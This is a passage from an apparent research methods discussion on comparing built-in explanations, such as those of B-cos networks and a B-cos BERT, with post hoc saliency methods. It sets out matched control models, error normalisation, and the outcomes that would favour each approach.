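Comparing explanations on one model doesn't show whether the built-in model was worth training. For that, it must be compared with an ordinary model of the same size, trained in the same way on the same data. Size matters because post hoc methods scored lower on deeper ResNets in the ImageNet benchmark, so a smaller built-in model would have an advantage unrelated to its record. Groß and colleagues' ReLU network, which has the same depth and width as their B-cos network, is a good control here, though a poor one for comparing explanations. The B-cos version of BERT lost about one percentage point of accuracy on two tasks and 4.21 points on film reviews.

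Post hoc methods should also run on the ordinary model, since that is the buyer's alternative. Errors in logits aren't comparable between models, but dividing each by the error of the calibration guess on the same model makes them comparable. Suppose the guess is off by 2 on the built-in model and the model's record is off by 0.5, so the record leaves 25% of the error. If the guess is off by 3 on the ordinary model and saliency is off by 0.6, saliency leaves 20%, and the buyer has little reason to accept lower accuracy to get the record.

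The results would favour built-in explanations if the record had a clearly lower error than every post hoc method on the same model, including when the route switches, and if shuffling the traces removed the advantage. To justify the design's drawbacks, the record would also need a lower error than saliency has on the ordinary model.

The results would favour saliency if it predicted the effects of direct changes to the route at least as well as the record did, or if it predicted as well on the ordinary model as the record did on the model with built-in explanations. A record that predicted well only while the route stayed the same would still help describe the decision, but would be a poor guide to changing it.

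The record might instead do better on changes to experts and concepts, while saliency does better on changes to words and pixels. The two would then be suited to different questions, and an average over all the interventions would mostly reflect how many of each kind the researchers included.
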